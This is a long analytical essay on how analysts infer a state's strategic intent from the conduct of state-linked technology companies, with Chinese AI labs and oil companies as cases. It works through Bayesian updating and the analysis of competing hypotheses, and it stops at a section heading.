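# Inferring State Intent from the Behavior of Technology Companies

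## What analysts are trying to learn about companies and states

Governments and researchers often try to work out what a foreign state wants by watching the technology companies linked to it. States keep their plans secret, but companies have to publish prices, sell products, hire people and sign contracts, and outsiders can see much of that. A company is state-linked if it has ties to a government through ownership, party organization, law, money, personnel or contracts, whether or not the government directs it. Analysts usually look for strategic intent, meaning a state's aim to gain military, political or coercive advantage, as distinct from a company's aim to make money. Most of the recent work concerns China, and much of it concerns artificial intelligence. Intent is hard to infer because the same act can have several different causes.

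### One act, four explanations

In early November 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI posted the weights of its flagship model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run and modify the model without going through its developer. The model was a strong one. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that at its October launch the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Analysts want to know why Moonshot gave it away.

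Moonshot may have released the weights for profit, and under this commercial explanation it would have done the same without the state. It had stopped taking new subscribers in July, three days after it unveiled the previous model, because it had run out of computing capacity. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can get. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on hardware they have already paid for, while Moonshot continues to sell its own subscriptions and access. Meta, an American company with no need to please Chinese officials, released the weights of its Llama models in 2023.

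Under the political-favor explanation, the company adopts the state's language or projects to win favor or money for itself. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", so a startup that gives away its model is also agreeing with the president. In Good Authority's *The State Department says the Chinese Communist Party controls Chinese companies* (2020), the Harvard professor Meg Rithmire described an older case from outside AI, the private company CEFC China Energy, which won over foreign elites by hinting at deep ties to China's leaders and attaching itself to their promises of growth and connectivity. Its bribery angered Western officials, and in 2018 the Chinese authorities detained its head.

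In the state-support explanation, the government has its own reasons for helping a company do more of what it already wanted to do. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, and that Beijing subsidizes access to existing models. How much this support matters is disputed. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the state has put its money into chips and has barely begun to fund the labs.

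Last, under the state-direction explanation, the company does something it would not have done without the state's instruction or pressure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argued that China used its enforcement campaign against internet platforms to push big companies toward core technologies such as AI. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee comes closest to applying this explanation to open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, and calls their distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy". As evidence, its foreword cites a State Council directive to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", plus state funds and cheap computing for developers that are losing money. This evidence fits state support at least as well, because a directive to build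 an ecosystem does not instruct a particular company, such as Moonshot, to release its models.

When profit and policy favor the same decision, nobody can distinguish these explanations by looking at the release itself. The explanations predict different behavior when profit and policy conflict.

| Explanation | Officials want models open, but closing them pays more | Officials want models to stay in China, but foreign users pay |
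|---|---|---|
| Commercial | The company closes its best models | It keeps selling and releasing abroad until an enforced rule stops it |
| Political-favor | It repeats the slogans, gives away a lesser model and closes the one that earns | It gives up only as much foreign business as the favor is worth |
| State-support | It stays open while subsidies cover the loss | It keeps going abroad unless officials make staying home worthwhile |
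| State-direction | It stays open at a loss | It withdraws at a loss |

Something like the middle column happened in April 2026. While officials were praising open source, Alibaba and Z.ai released new leading models that outsiders could not download. ChinaTalk's explanation was that the teams needed to make money. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy said in the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Chang reported in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* that Meta was pulling back from open models too. This is decent evidence against the idea that Beijing was making the two Chinese companies give their models away. It isn't conclusive, because officials can praise open source without requiring it, and the result would have been the same if they had never issued an order.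 The retreat also didn't last everywhere. By about August, Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* was describing the opposite trend, again for commercial reasons.

The four explanations in the table apply to individual acts rather than whole companies, so one company can supply examples of all four. A company that obeys an enforced law may still be purely commercial, since disobeying would cost it more. If Beijing banned open releases tomorrow and Moonshot complied, its compliance would be state-directed, but its November release would not be.

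### Capability, control and intent

Even after an analyst has established why a company acted, questions about the state remain. People often confuse three of them: what the company can do for the state (capability), what the state could make the company do (control), and what the state wants (intent).

The American litigation over TikTok illustrates the difference. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell it or lose the US market, and the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the law. Capability was easy to establish, since TikTok had more than 170 million monthly users in the United States and collected their locations, keystroke patterns and browsing histories. The government also had substantial evidence of control. When the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) heard the case, it noted that ByteDance is subject to laws that require it to "assist or cooperate" with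 Chinese intelligence work. In 2022 a Communist Party committee inside the company had at least 138 members, including senior managers.

The evidence of intent was thinner. The government predicted that ByteDance would try to comply if Beijing asked it to manipulate what Americans saw. But it also acknowledged that it "lacks specific intelligence" that Beijing had ever forced TikTok to do so in the United States, a passage that the magazine Reason quoted in criticizing the ruling. The government's evidence was indirect. It said ByteDance had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand, and Chinese hackers had taken personnel files from a US government agency and financial data on 147 million Americans. Those thefts are good evidence that China wants such data, but only weak evidence that it planned to get more through TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the law "even if China has not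 yet leveraged" its relationship with ByteDance to reach users' data, as the Missoula Current reported. The judges could do so because they were ruling on a vulnerability and gave weight to the government's forecast. They did not decide what Beijing intended for TikTok, so the rulings are not proof of it.

Control can also mislead analysts, because a state that can direct a company may not be doing so. Rithmire's Good Authority article describes an apparent bid by a state-funded, politically connected Chinese company for Micron, an American chipmaker that supplies the US military. Washington was unlikely to approve it. The bid drew attention to China's pursuit of chip technology, and the backlash included a new US law that widened the review of Chinese investment. By the end of 2018, Chinese investment in American technology companies had fallen to almost nothing. In Rithmire's reading, the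 company was damaging Beijing's interests. That seems more likely than Beijing having backed the bid and miscalculated, because the company's chief executive was then forced out.

### Dual-use technology and military-civil fusion

Capability is an imperfect guide to intent because companies rarely make things that only armies could use. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and AI is close to a pure case. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as enabling a wide range of both. The House Homeland Security Committee gives the example of Zhipu, a company that now calls itself Z.ai. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. That ability could help a bank's security team find holes in its own systems or a military hacking unit break into someone else's. Zhipu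 could have built the model without a military customer in mind, because models that are good at writing software tend to be good at breaking it. And because the weights are public, the Chinese and American armed forces can both download them.

China is also deliberately trying to join its civilian and military industry and research, so that each can draw on the other's money, people and inventions. Xi made this policy, called military-civil fusion, a national strategy in 2015. Luong notes that the 2017 national AI plan similarly encouraged the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transportation and public administration, as well as in military applications.

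The policy is real evidence that Beijing wants its armed forces to benefit from commercial technology in general, but it does not identify which companies have done military work or whether they sought it. A company can advertise its enthusiasm for fusion just to attract grants. Other governments want something similar. The Pentagon buys from commercial technology companies and courts startups, and few people infer that every American software company is an arm of the military.

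### Who makes the judgment, and which mistake they fear

An analyst can raise a false alarm by reading strategic intent into behavior that had none, or miss a threat by reading behavior as commercial when it served a strategic purpose. The evidence in this field is usually too weak to rule out either error, so the conclusion depends a good deal on which error the person judging would rather make.

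Legislators decide whether to pass bans and spend money, and the House Homeland Security Committee clearly fears acting too late. In their foreword, the chairmen recall that a House committee warned about the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, that small American carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap and worked, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. "The response came far too late", they write. Intelligence agencies, whose job is to warn, probably also fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, since false alarms seldom lead to an inquiry the way unpredicted disasters do.

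Offices that act against individual companies have more reason to worry about false alarms. A company can sue over a sanctions listing, and officials must then defend the listing with a record. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, defines threat as a function of "intent and capability" and must base its analysis on credible evidence, so on paper it cannot block a deal on capability alone.

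Academics mostly want an accurate account of how Chinese companies and officials behave, and no one blames them if a network turns out to be compromised. Rithmire warns that treating every act of a Chinese company as part of Beijing's plan leads to misunderstanding and perhaps overreaction. Think tanks write for governments and businesses that are deciding whether to rely on Chinese technology. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes cheap open models as a bid for market share and worries about European dependence, which would be a problem under any of the four explanations. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, names five reinforcing factors, including low training costs, geopolitical prestige, state-led capital and the wish to undercut American labs. All five may be at work, but a list that long is hard to test, because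 almost anything a company does will fit some item on it.

The effect of these different fears can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a company's behavior serves a strategic purpose, *M* the cost of a missed threat and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If restricting the company would fully prevent the harm, restriction has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when

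*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A legislator who thinks a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once *p* passes 10%, while a scholar who weighs the two equally should wait until it reaches 50%. If both read the evidence the same way and put *p* at 20%, the legislator should act and the scholar should wait. A restriction is therefore poor evidence of what the people who imposed it believe about intent, since they may have thought the threat unlikely and acted anyway. It is also easy to underestimate *F*, the harm from a false alarm, which includes lost trade, cheap tools forgone, and the chance that the other state takes the restriction as hostile and responds in kind, a spiral that scholars call the security dilemma.

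### Why intent is harder to verify than capability

Anyone can test what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do, as Willison did on the day it came out, but no such test exists for what Chinese officials want from it. A single report from the summer of 2026 contains most of the reasons why.

Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported for Reuters that China's Ministry of Commerce had been holding secret talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. The report relied on three people who were not authorized to speak, and neither the ministries nor the companies answered questions. Outsiders learned that officials were considering limits, but not how the limits would work or whether they would be imposed.

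People within a state also want different things. The State Council had called for an open-source ecosystem with influence abroad, but the commerce ministry was now discussing how to keep the best models at home, with officials from the state planning agency present. Legal experts at a May roundtable, whose discussion appeared in a journal of China's highest court, had proposed a middle course of light filing rules for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and, for the most sensitive, a ban on public release or a limit to domestic use. China may not yet have had a single intent. An analyst who treats one of these documents as the state's intent is taking a side in a debate that officials had not settled.

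A state's aims also change. Two of Potkin's sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an American model with strong hacking skills, and feared that Washington might use it against China. A government that saw open models mainly as a way to win users could come to see them as an asset to guard, and analysts could not infer that change from the companies' earlier releases. Xi's call for open source and sharing came in the same month as Potkin's report. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November, so whatever officials had decided by then did not stop one of the country's best models from going abroad.

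Governments can make their intentions clearer through costly signals, acts with drawbacks that would deter a state with other aims, but companies complicate this too. CSET points out that private firms lead much of AI development, that their interests may differ from those of their home state, and that not every signal is intentional. For example, a foreign ministry may look for strategic meaning in a price cut that a company made only to attract customers.

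Officials often fall back on evidence of capability and control, which change slowly and leave records. This is reasonable, since a party committee and an intelligence law will remain in place after this year's policy has changed. But such evidence barely distinguishes one company from another. A Chinese company that makes rice cookers is subject to the same national security laws as one that makes hacking tools, so an analyst who considers only those laws will reach the same conclusion about both.

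## How evidence should change a judgment of intent

Other evidence does distinguish one company from another, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much that evidence should change a judgment. But analysts have to supply the estimates that the rule combines, and several common mistakes in making those estimates can make weak evidence look strong.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If there is a 10% chance that the state directed a decision, the odds are 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives, the analyst multiplies:

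*posterior odds* = *prior odds* × *likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if the other is true. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how CIA analysts tried out Bayes' rule, and gives the example of a foreign army moving troops to a border. If such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

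In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the state directed a company and, to keep the arithmetic simple, treats the commercial explanation as the only alternative. The analyst then checks whether the company gets a subsidy and whether it has done something that cost it a lot of money.

| Finding | Share of directed companies | Share of commercial companies | Likelihood ratio | New probability of direction |
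|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| No subsidy | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Costly act | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |
| No costly act | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 6.6% |

In the example, finding a subsidy barely changes the probability that a company is directed, because almost all directed and commercial companies have one. It can feel like confirmation if the analyst considers only the directed companies. A missing subsidy would be much more informative, but the analyst will rarely come across a company without one.

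The costly act is eight times as common among directed companies, yet a company that performs it is still slightly less likely than not to be directed. Among 1,000 companies, the state would direct 100, and 40 of those would perform the act. Of the 900 commercial companies, 45 would also perform it. The state would therefore direct 40 of the 85 companies that performed the act, or 47%.

Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, worked through a similar case for the CIA in the 1970s. Israel's finance minister had said on the radio that the economy was one of war and scarcity. Schweitzer supposed that an analyst put the chance of such a remark at 99% if Israel was planning to attack Syria and 80% if it wasn't. The remark would then raise a prior probability of 10% that Israel was planning an attack to only 12%.

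The conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody has a reliable base rate for state direction. An analyst who started at 50% would finish at 89% after the same costly act. Publishing the likelihood ratio along with the conclusion is useful because readers who disagree with the prior can substitute their own.

People tend to combine evidence badly when they don't do the arithmetic. In an experiment described in a CIA article, people read a series of events and judged how much more likely each would be before a war than in peacetime. When the ratios they gave implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, they typically estimated the odds at 2 to 1.

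### When several signs repeat one fact

Suppose the analyst has three indicators instead of the costly act. A ministry has named the company to a national AI program, a city has given it a grant, and a think tank has called it a national champion. Each seems twice as likely if the state directs the company as if it does not. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises the probability from 10% to 47%, just as the costly act did.

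But the city may have given the grant because the company was in the program, and the think tank may have relied on the ministry's list. If so, there is only one independent piece of evidence, the correct ratio is 2, and the probability is 18%.

Most real cases fall in between. The analyst should ask how much more likely the grant is under state direction than without it, *given that the company is already in the program*. If that ratio is 1.3 for the grant and 1.1 for the think tank's description, the combined ratio is about 2.9 and the probability is 24%. Schweitzer's group used a cruder remedy and asked any analyst who thought two items overlapped to rate only one of them.

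### When analysts look only at suspects

Analysts tend to study companies that already worry them. Suppose they find ties to military universities at 30 of 40 suspect companies. If 75% of ordinary technology companies have the same ties, the ties are not a sign of state direction, but analysts can only learn this by checking some ordinary companies.

People are poor at noticing this gap. The CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999) describes an experiment in which nurses looked through 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a symptom was related to a disease. Half the patients with the symptom and half of those without it had the disease, so there was no relationship. Eighteen of the 19 nurses who saw this set thought there was one. More than half of them had considered only the cards that showed both. To judge correctly, they needed all four counts: symptom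 with disease, symptom alone, disease alone, and neither.

Searching harder can also mislead an analyst, even when every link found is real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quick search finds a military link at 30% of directed companies and 5% of commercial ones, a ratio of 6. A search lasting months finds one at 90% and 80%, a ratio of about 1.1. If an analyst starts with a 10% chance of direction, finds a link after months of searching, and applies the ratio for a quick search, the estimate will rise to 40% when it should be 11%. Finding no link in the long search would be stronger evidence than finding one, because it would halve the odds of direction.

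### When an explanation stretches to fit anything

An analyst says Beijing wants to spread Chinese technology when one Chinese company releases its model's weights, and that Beijing wants to guard it when another company withholds its weights. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but if release was 90% likely under state direction, withholding was only 10% likely, and the analyst can't claim afterward that it was 90% likely too. An analyst who has no idea which outcome a directing state would want should give each 50%. If companies acting for commercial reasons also split about evenly, neither outcome is evidence for or against state direction.

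Zlotnick found the same problem with broad alternatives such as "no invasion". When a big power moves troops toward a small neighbor, analysts may decide that it is only applying pressure, which counts as no invasion. The troop movement then seems about as likely whether or not an invasion is coming, so it stops counting as a warning. Analysts may be right to do this, since powers do bluff, but they need to have decided beforehand how likely a bluff was.

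"Not directed" is another broad alternative, because it includes political favor and state support as well as ordinary commerce. In the invented example, suppose that state support accounts for 20 of the 90 percentage points assigned to "not directed", and that 30% of supported companies perform the costly act because subsidies cover the loss. The chance of direction after the act is then about 30%, compared with 47% in the simpler calculation.

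The explanation that people stretch often involves a plan. The same CIA chapter says that people overestimate how far foreign governments follow coherent, centrally directed policies, and underestimate the role of accident, blunder and bargaining among agencies. Those causes leave few records at the time and make a worse story. Working out a detailed scenario can add to the error. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* says that doing so makes an event easier to imagine, and so it seems more probable. An analyst who spends a month working out how Beijing might use a company will probably become more worried, even without finding new facts.

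### Acts against the company's own interest

The costly act had a high likelihood ratio mainly because so few commercial companies (5%) would do it. Profitable behavior is common under every explanation, so its ratio stays close to 1. If a company keeps serving foreign customers after officials have pressed it to stop, the ratio is well below 1 and the chance of state direction falls.

A company's interest can be hard to identify. A startup may lose money for years to win customers it hopes to charge later, and outsiders can mistake this investment for obedience to the state. It helps to ask whether private investors are knowingly funding the losses. A manager may also cut prices to a loss because every rival has cut theirs and losing customers looks worse. In that case, companies with no ties to the state will be doing the same.

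Soft credit, meaning loans that banks keep renewing for a borrower who can't repay, lets a company go on losing money even if no one ordered it to. If officials are behind the loans, the loans are evidence of state support but not of state direction. A company may also lose money because its managers are bad at their jobs. In the invented example, if reasons like these lead 20% of commercial companies to perform the costly act instead of 5%, the ratio drops from 8 to 2 and the resulting probability from 47% to 18%.

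The report of the act may also be wrong. Suppose a fairly good press reports 90% of real costly acts, but also reports one at 5% of the companies that did no such thing. The ratio then falls to about 4.2 and the probability to 32%, because the act is so rare among commercial companies that false reports about them slightly outnumber the true ones. Zlotnick pointed out that analysts judge such reports partly by what they already believe. In 1962, those who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to put missiles in Cuba had trouble believing refugees who said they had seen them.

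### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

Few analysts work with explicit probabilities, but many learn the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. He worried that analysts pick the most likely answer early, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and don't notice that the evidence fits other answers equally well.

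The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. They are easier to follow with an example, such as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

1. List the possible explanations, with help from people who think differently. Keep any that lack proof, and drop only those that the evidence contradicts. For Moonshot, these are the commercial, political-favor, state-support and state-direction explanations.
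2. List the evidence and assumptions, including anything missing that ought to be there if an explanation were true.
3. Draw a matrix with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that fits all of them. Heuer compared it to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.
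5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that decide the result, and ask what would happen if they were wrong or if someone had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Name in advance the future events that would change the conclusion.

A small matrix for Moonshot might look like this. The marks are illustrative judgments.

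| Evidence | Commercial | Political favor | State support | State direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It released the weights of a leading model | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The State Council had called for an open-source ecosystem | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It had run short of computing capacity in July | Consistent | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
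| Officials had discussed limiting foreign access that summer | Neutral | Inconsistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |

The analyst removes the top two rows at step 4. At step 5 the commercial and state-support explanations tie, because no evidence counts against either. The capacity shortage makes no difference, because the method counts only inconsistent evidence. Step 6 shows that even this result is fragile, because the last row depends on Potkin's unnamed sources and officials may have changed their minds by November. If they had, all four explanations would tie. For step 8, the analyst might note that if releases continued after paying customers had left for free copies, this would count against the commercial explanation.

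Heuer also advised analysts who find no evidence for a claim to ask whether evidence would be visible if the claim were true. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India, which had reason to hide its preparations, then tested them. A secret order to a company would also leave little trace. If outsiders would see nothing 90% of the time even if there was an order, seeing nothing lowers the estimated probability of an order from 10% only to about 9%.

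### How the method did in experiments

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The other half could work however they liked.

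All 50 analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also learned 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and what share of each tribe had each trait. A truth serum in the story removed any doubt about his answers. Bayes' rule gave a 46% chance that he belonged to the second-largest tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the largest. The population shares were essential, because the 12 facts alone point slightly toward the smallest tribe.

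The method made almost no difference to the answers. In the ACH group, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the control group, and a random guess would have been right 25% of the time. Only 12% of the ACH group used the population shares, against 52% of the control group, probably because none of the method's eight steps involves base rates. The trained analysts didn't follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as it requires. Just 64% reached a conclusion that matched their own matrix, while all 16 untrained analysts whom the researchers could check this way were consistent.

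ACH did improve some habits. In the trained group, 60% checked how much their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, while only one untrained analyst did. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the ACH group was also much better at judging which facts were useful. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the control group. The same 50 people gave these ratings after the task, so this is not a second independent test.

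That skill did not produce more accurate probabilities. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, a gap that could be due to chance, and random numbers would have scored 0.33. Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, on average 177% with ACH and 154% without. Correcting the totals to 100% and then averaging all 50 analysts cut the error by 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from smoothing out extreme guesses, since averaging helped random numbers about as much. But it also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it could not do for random numbers, and most of the reduction in error came from combining only two or three people.

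Real evidence is vaguer than this. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which graffiti was the work of either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. The cases had no right answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH users were no more consistent than the rest. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, ACH users rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious worsened the error. This is a serious weakness for judging companies, because a single program or press report can fill several rows of a matrix.

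Other researchers have also found little benefit. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that ACH reduced bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, though they had only 24 participants. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, studied 191 law students, some taught ACH and the others taught about biases in general. The ACH students were no better at seeking evidence that might clear a suspect, and only about a third of them reported using the matrix. Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, reviewed six experiments, found little or no overall benefit, and advised agencies not to make the method compulsory. Mandel worked on several of those experiments as well as the review, so the evidence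 is less independent than six experiments would suggest, but the other teams' results are similar.

Defenders of ACH can fairly answer that these tasks came with the explanations already listed. Analysts judging a foreign state have to think of the explanations themselves, and prompting them to do so may be the most useful thing ACH does. Dhami and colleagues doubt that a method that failed on a tidy problem would work on a messy one. They are probably right about the counting in step 5, which discards supporting evidence and ignores base rates. Their experiment is weak evidence about step 1, listing the explanations, because nearly everyone copied the four tribes from the page. An analyst could reasonably still list explanations and look for evidence that distinguishes them, then combine that evidence using Bayes' rule.

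### Turning intent into dated forecasts

Nobody will ever be able to mark an answer to "What does China want from open-weight models?" right or wrong. Schweitzer's office at the CIA had the same problem with the Middle East, so it replaced the general question with four statements, one of which was that Syria planned to begin major military action against Israel within 30 days. Each analyst gave the four statements probabilities that added up to 100%, then rated how likely each new piece of evidence would be if each statement were true. The analysts worked separately so that nobody could dominate the group.

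Even these statements were about plans, and if Syria had planned an attack and called it off, the outcome would have looked the same as if it had never planned one. Forecasts are easier to score when they concern conduct outsiders can see, with a deadline and an agreed source for the answer. For example, forecasters could predict whether Moonshot will post the weights of its next flagship model on Hugging Face within 60 days of launch.

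The analyst then estimates how likely the outcome is under each explanation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company under orders to keep its models open would post the weights 90% of the time and a commercial company 60% of the time. With a 10% prior for direction, the forecast is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60%, or 63%. If Moonshot posts the weights, the chance of direction rises to 14%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 3%. If both explanations had given the same figure, the result could have tested the analyst's forecasting skill but would not have changed the chance of direction.

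The question is more useful if it includes a condition under which profit and policy favor different actions. The analyst could ask whether Moonshot will still release its next model openly if its main Chinese rivals have closed theirs to earn more. If the probability of a release is then 80% under state direction and 20% under the commercial explanation, a release would raise the probability of direction to 31%. The rivals may never close their models, though, in which case the question is void.

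A forecast covers what a company will do but not why, so one that comes true for commercial reasons can seem to support a theory about the state. Forecasts with short deadlines can also miss long-term plans. A government that intends to exploit its companies in ten years may do nothing unusual this year, and every 30-day forecast of no change will be correct until the plan begins. Schweitzer reported that the CIA exercise had successfully predicted "non-events", but acknowledged that its value was hard to know until one of the feared events occurred. He also warned that a question could become so simple that its answer was no longer interesting.

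A state's intent can change between forecasts. Zlotnick noted that a hypothesis about Soviet policy on January 15 is not quite the same hypothesis on February 15, so old evidence gradually loses its value. Schweitzer's group therefore dropped older ratings and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence. An analyst in Washington also has to account for American actions. When President Kennedy warned Moscow in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba, an analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically might have treated the warning as a sign that missiles were coming, though Kennedy hoped it would stop them. Similarly, American export controls provide little evidence of what Beijing wanted before, but they may change what it wants next, so a forecast made before they took effect needs a new estimate.

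## Ownership, party, law and subsidies as evidence of state control

Forecasts take months to resolve, so analysts usually begin with links they can look up immediately: who owns a company's shares, whether it has a Communist Party committee, which laws apply to it, who subsidizes it and what political posts its founder holds. Each link gives the state some power over the company. But states often don't use that power, and most of these links are so common in China that finding one is only weak evidence that the state directs the company.

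### Why owning a company may not be enough to control it

A state that works through a company faces a principal-agent problem. The company (the agent) has its own aims and knows more about its business than the state (the principal) does, so it can pursue those aims without the state noticing. In *Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Norris (2010) applied this idea to Chinese companies abroad and proposed five conditions that determine whether a state can control a company. The table lists these conditions alongside one of his cases, China's national oil companies.

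| Condition | Control is easier when | The oil companies |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible goals | The company gains by doing what the state wants | Both sides wanted foreign oil, but the state bore the diplomatic costs |
| Market structure | A handful of companies compete | Three companies controlled nearly the whole industry |
| Unity of the state | Ministries, provinces and factions agree | Ministries competed for influence unless top leaders stepped in |
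| Reporting relationship | The state owns the company, appoints its managers or finances it | The state owned them, but their heads often outranked the regulators |
| Relative resources | Officials have more staff, money and expertise than the company | The industry's experts worked for the companies |

The market condition doesn't predict much, because it can explain both success and failure of state control with the same number of companies. Officials can't monitor thousands of small companies, but a company without rivals can resist them because officials have no other company to turn to. Norris therefore expected control to be easiest with two to six competitors. China's oil industry had three, yet he still counted its concentration as a source of the companies' power.

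Norris's measure of control is also broad. He counts it as control when companies did what the state wanted. By that standard, the Taiwanese businesses that moved into China in the 1980s and 1990s were a success for Chinese statecraft, though they came for profit and Beijing attracted them with tax breaks, land and legal protection. The case shows that Beijing supported these companies, but not that it could make a company do something it would otherwise have refused.

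### How China's oil companies got ahead of the state

A ministry ran China's oil industry until the 1980s, when the government moved its assets into three companies, CNOOC, Sinopec and CNPC. The experts moved too, and the petroleum minister became head of CNPC and kept his rank. The bureau that later regulated the industry had 90 staff to deal with CNPC, Sinopec and the 7,500 enterprises under them, and it often deferred to the companies.

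Formally, the state had almost complete control of the companies. It kept between 71% and 90% of the shares when they listed their best assets on stock exchanges in 2000 and 2001. Yet CNPC had begun expanding abroad on its own initiative in 1991. It recognized before officials did that China's aging fields would not meet demand, and foreign fields looked like a better investment. Regulators could still slow it down because even small foreign deals needed their approval, and its first purchases were modest, such as a $5 million stake in a Canadian oil field. The government endorsed the search for foreign oil only at the end of 1993, and later made foreign expansion a national strategy called "Going Out". An analyst who knew about the strategy but not its history could easily have concluded that Beijing had sent the companies abroad.

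The most damaging result was in Sudan, where CNPC bought an oil concession in 1995 and soon took 40% of a larger project. Many Western companies were avoiding the country. Beijing wanted the oil, but as fighting in Darfur worsened, activists blamed China for helping to fund and arm the Sudanese government. In 2007 President Hu Jintao pressed Sudan to accept a peacekeeping force that China had at first opposed. CNPC and Sinopec also often competed for the same foreign assets, which a state directing both companies would have had little reason to want.

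The state did recover some control. Norris credits cheap loans from state banks, tighter approval rules and, above all, the attention of top leaders, who could end disputes among ministries and block an executive's promotion within the Party. But leaders have little time and usually stepped in only after a crisis.

In a review of Norris's later book on the subject, Verma (2016, *Book Review*) called the evidence that the state controlled CNPC in Sudan circumstantial. Verma argued that the company was too rich to need state loans and had a patron in Zhou Yongkang, a former CNPC chief who had joined China's top leadership. This is a fair objection to the idea that the state controlled CNPC through loans. It is a weaker objection to the idea of control through promotions, because managers at rich companies still want to be promoted.

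Chinalco, an aluminum producer also owned by the state, was easier to steer. In late 2007 the mining company BHP Billiton offered to merge with its rival Rio Tinto, which would have left two suppliers with more than 70% of the world's seaborne iron ore. China's steel association complained to the government, and people familiar with the events said officials called in several state companies. At the end of January 2008, Chinalco spent $14 billion on 9% of Rio Tinto, with backing from the state's China Development Bank. China's foreign minister said the government had played no part in the decision, but Norris concludes that it had, partly from his own interviews.

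Officials had agreed on one aim in this case, and they funded the purchase. Chinalco also wanted to expand beyond aluminum, so the state may have been supporting an ambition the company already had. Either way, nobody could have predicted from the share registers that Chinalco would follow the state's lead more closely than CNPC.

### State shareholders and joint ventures

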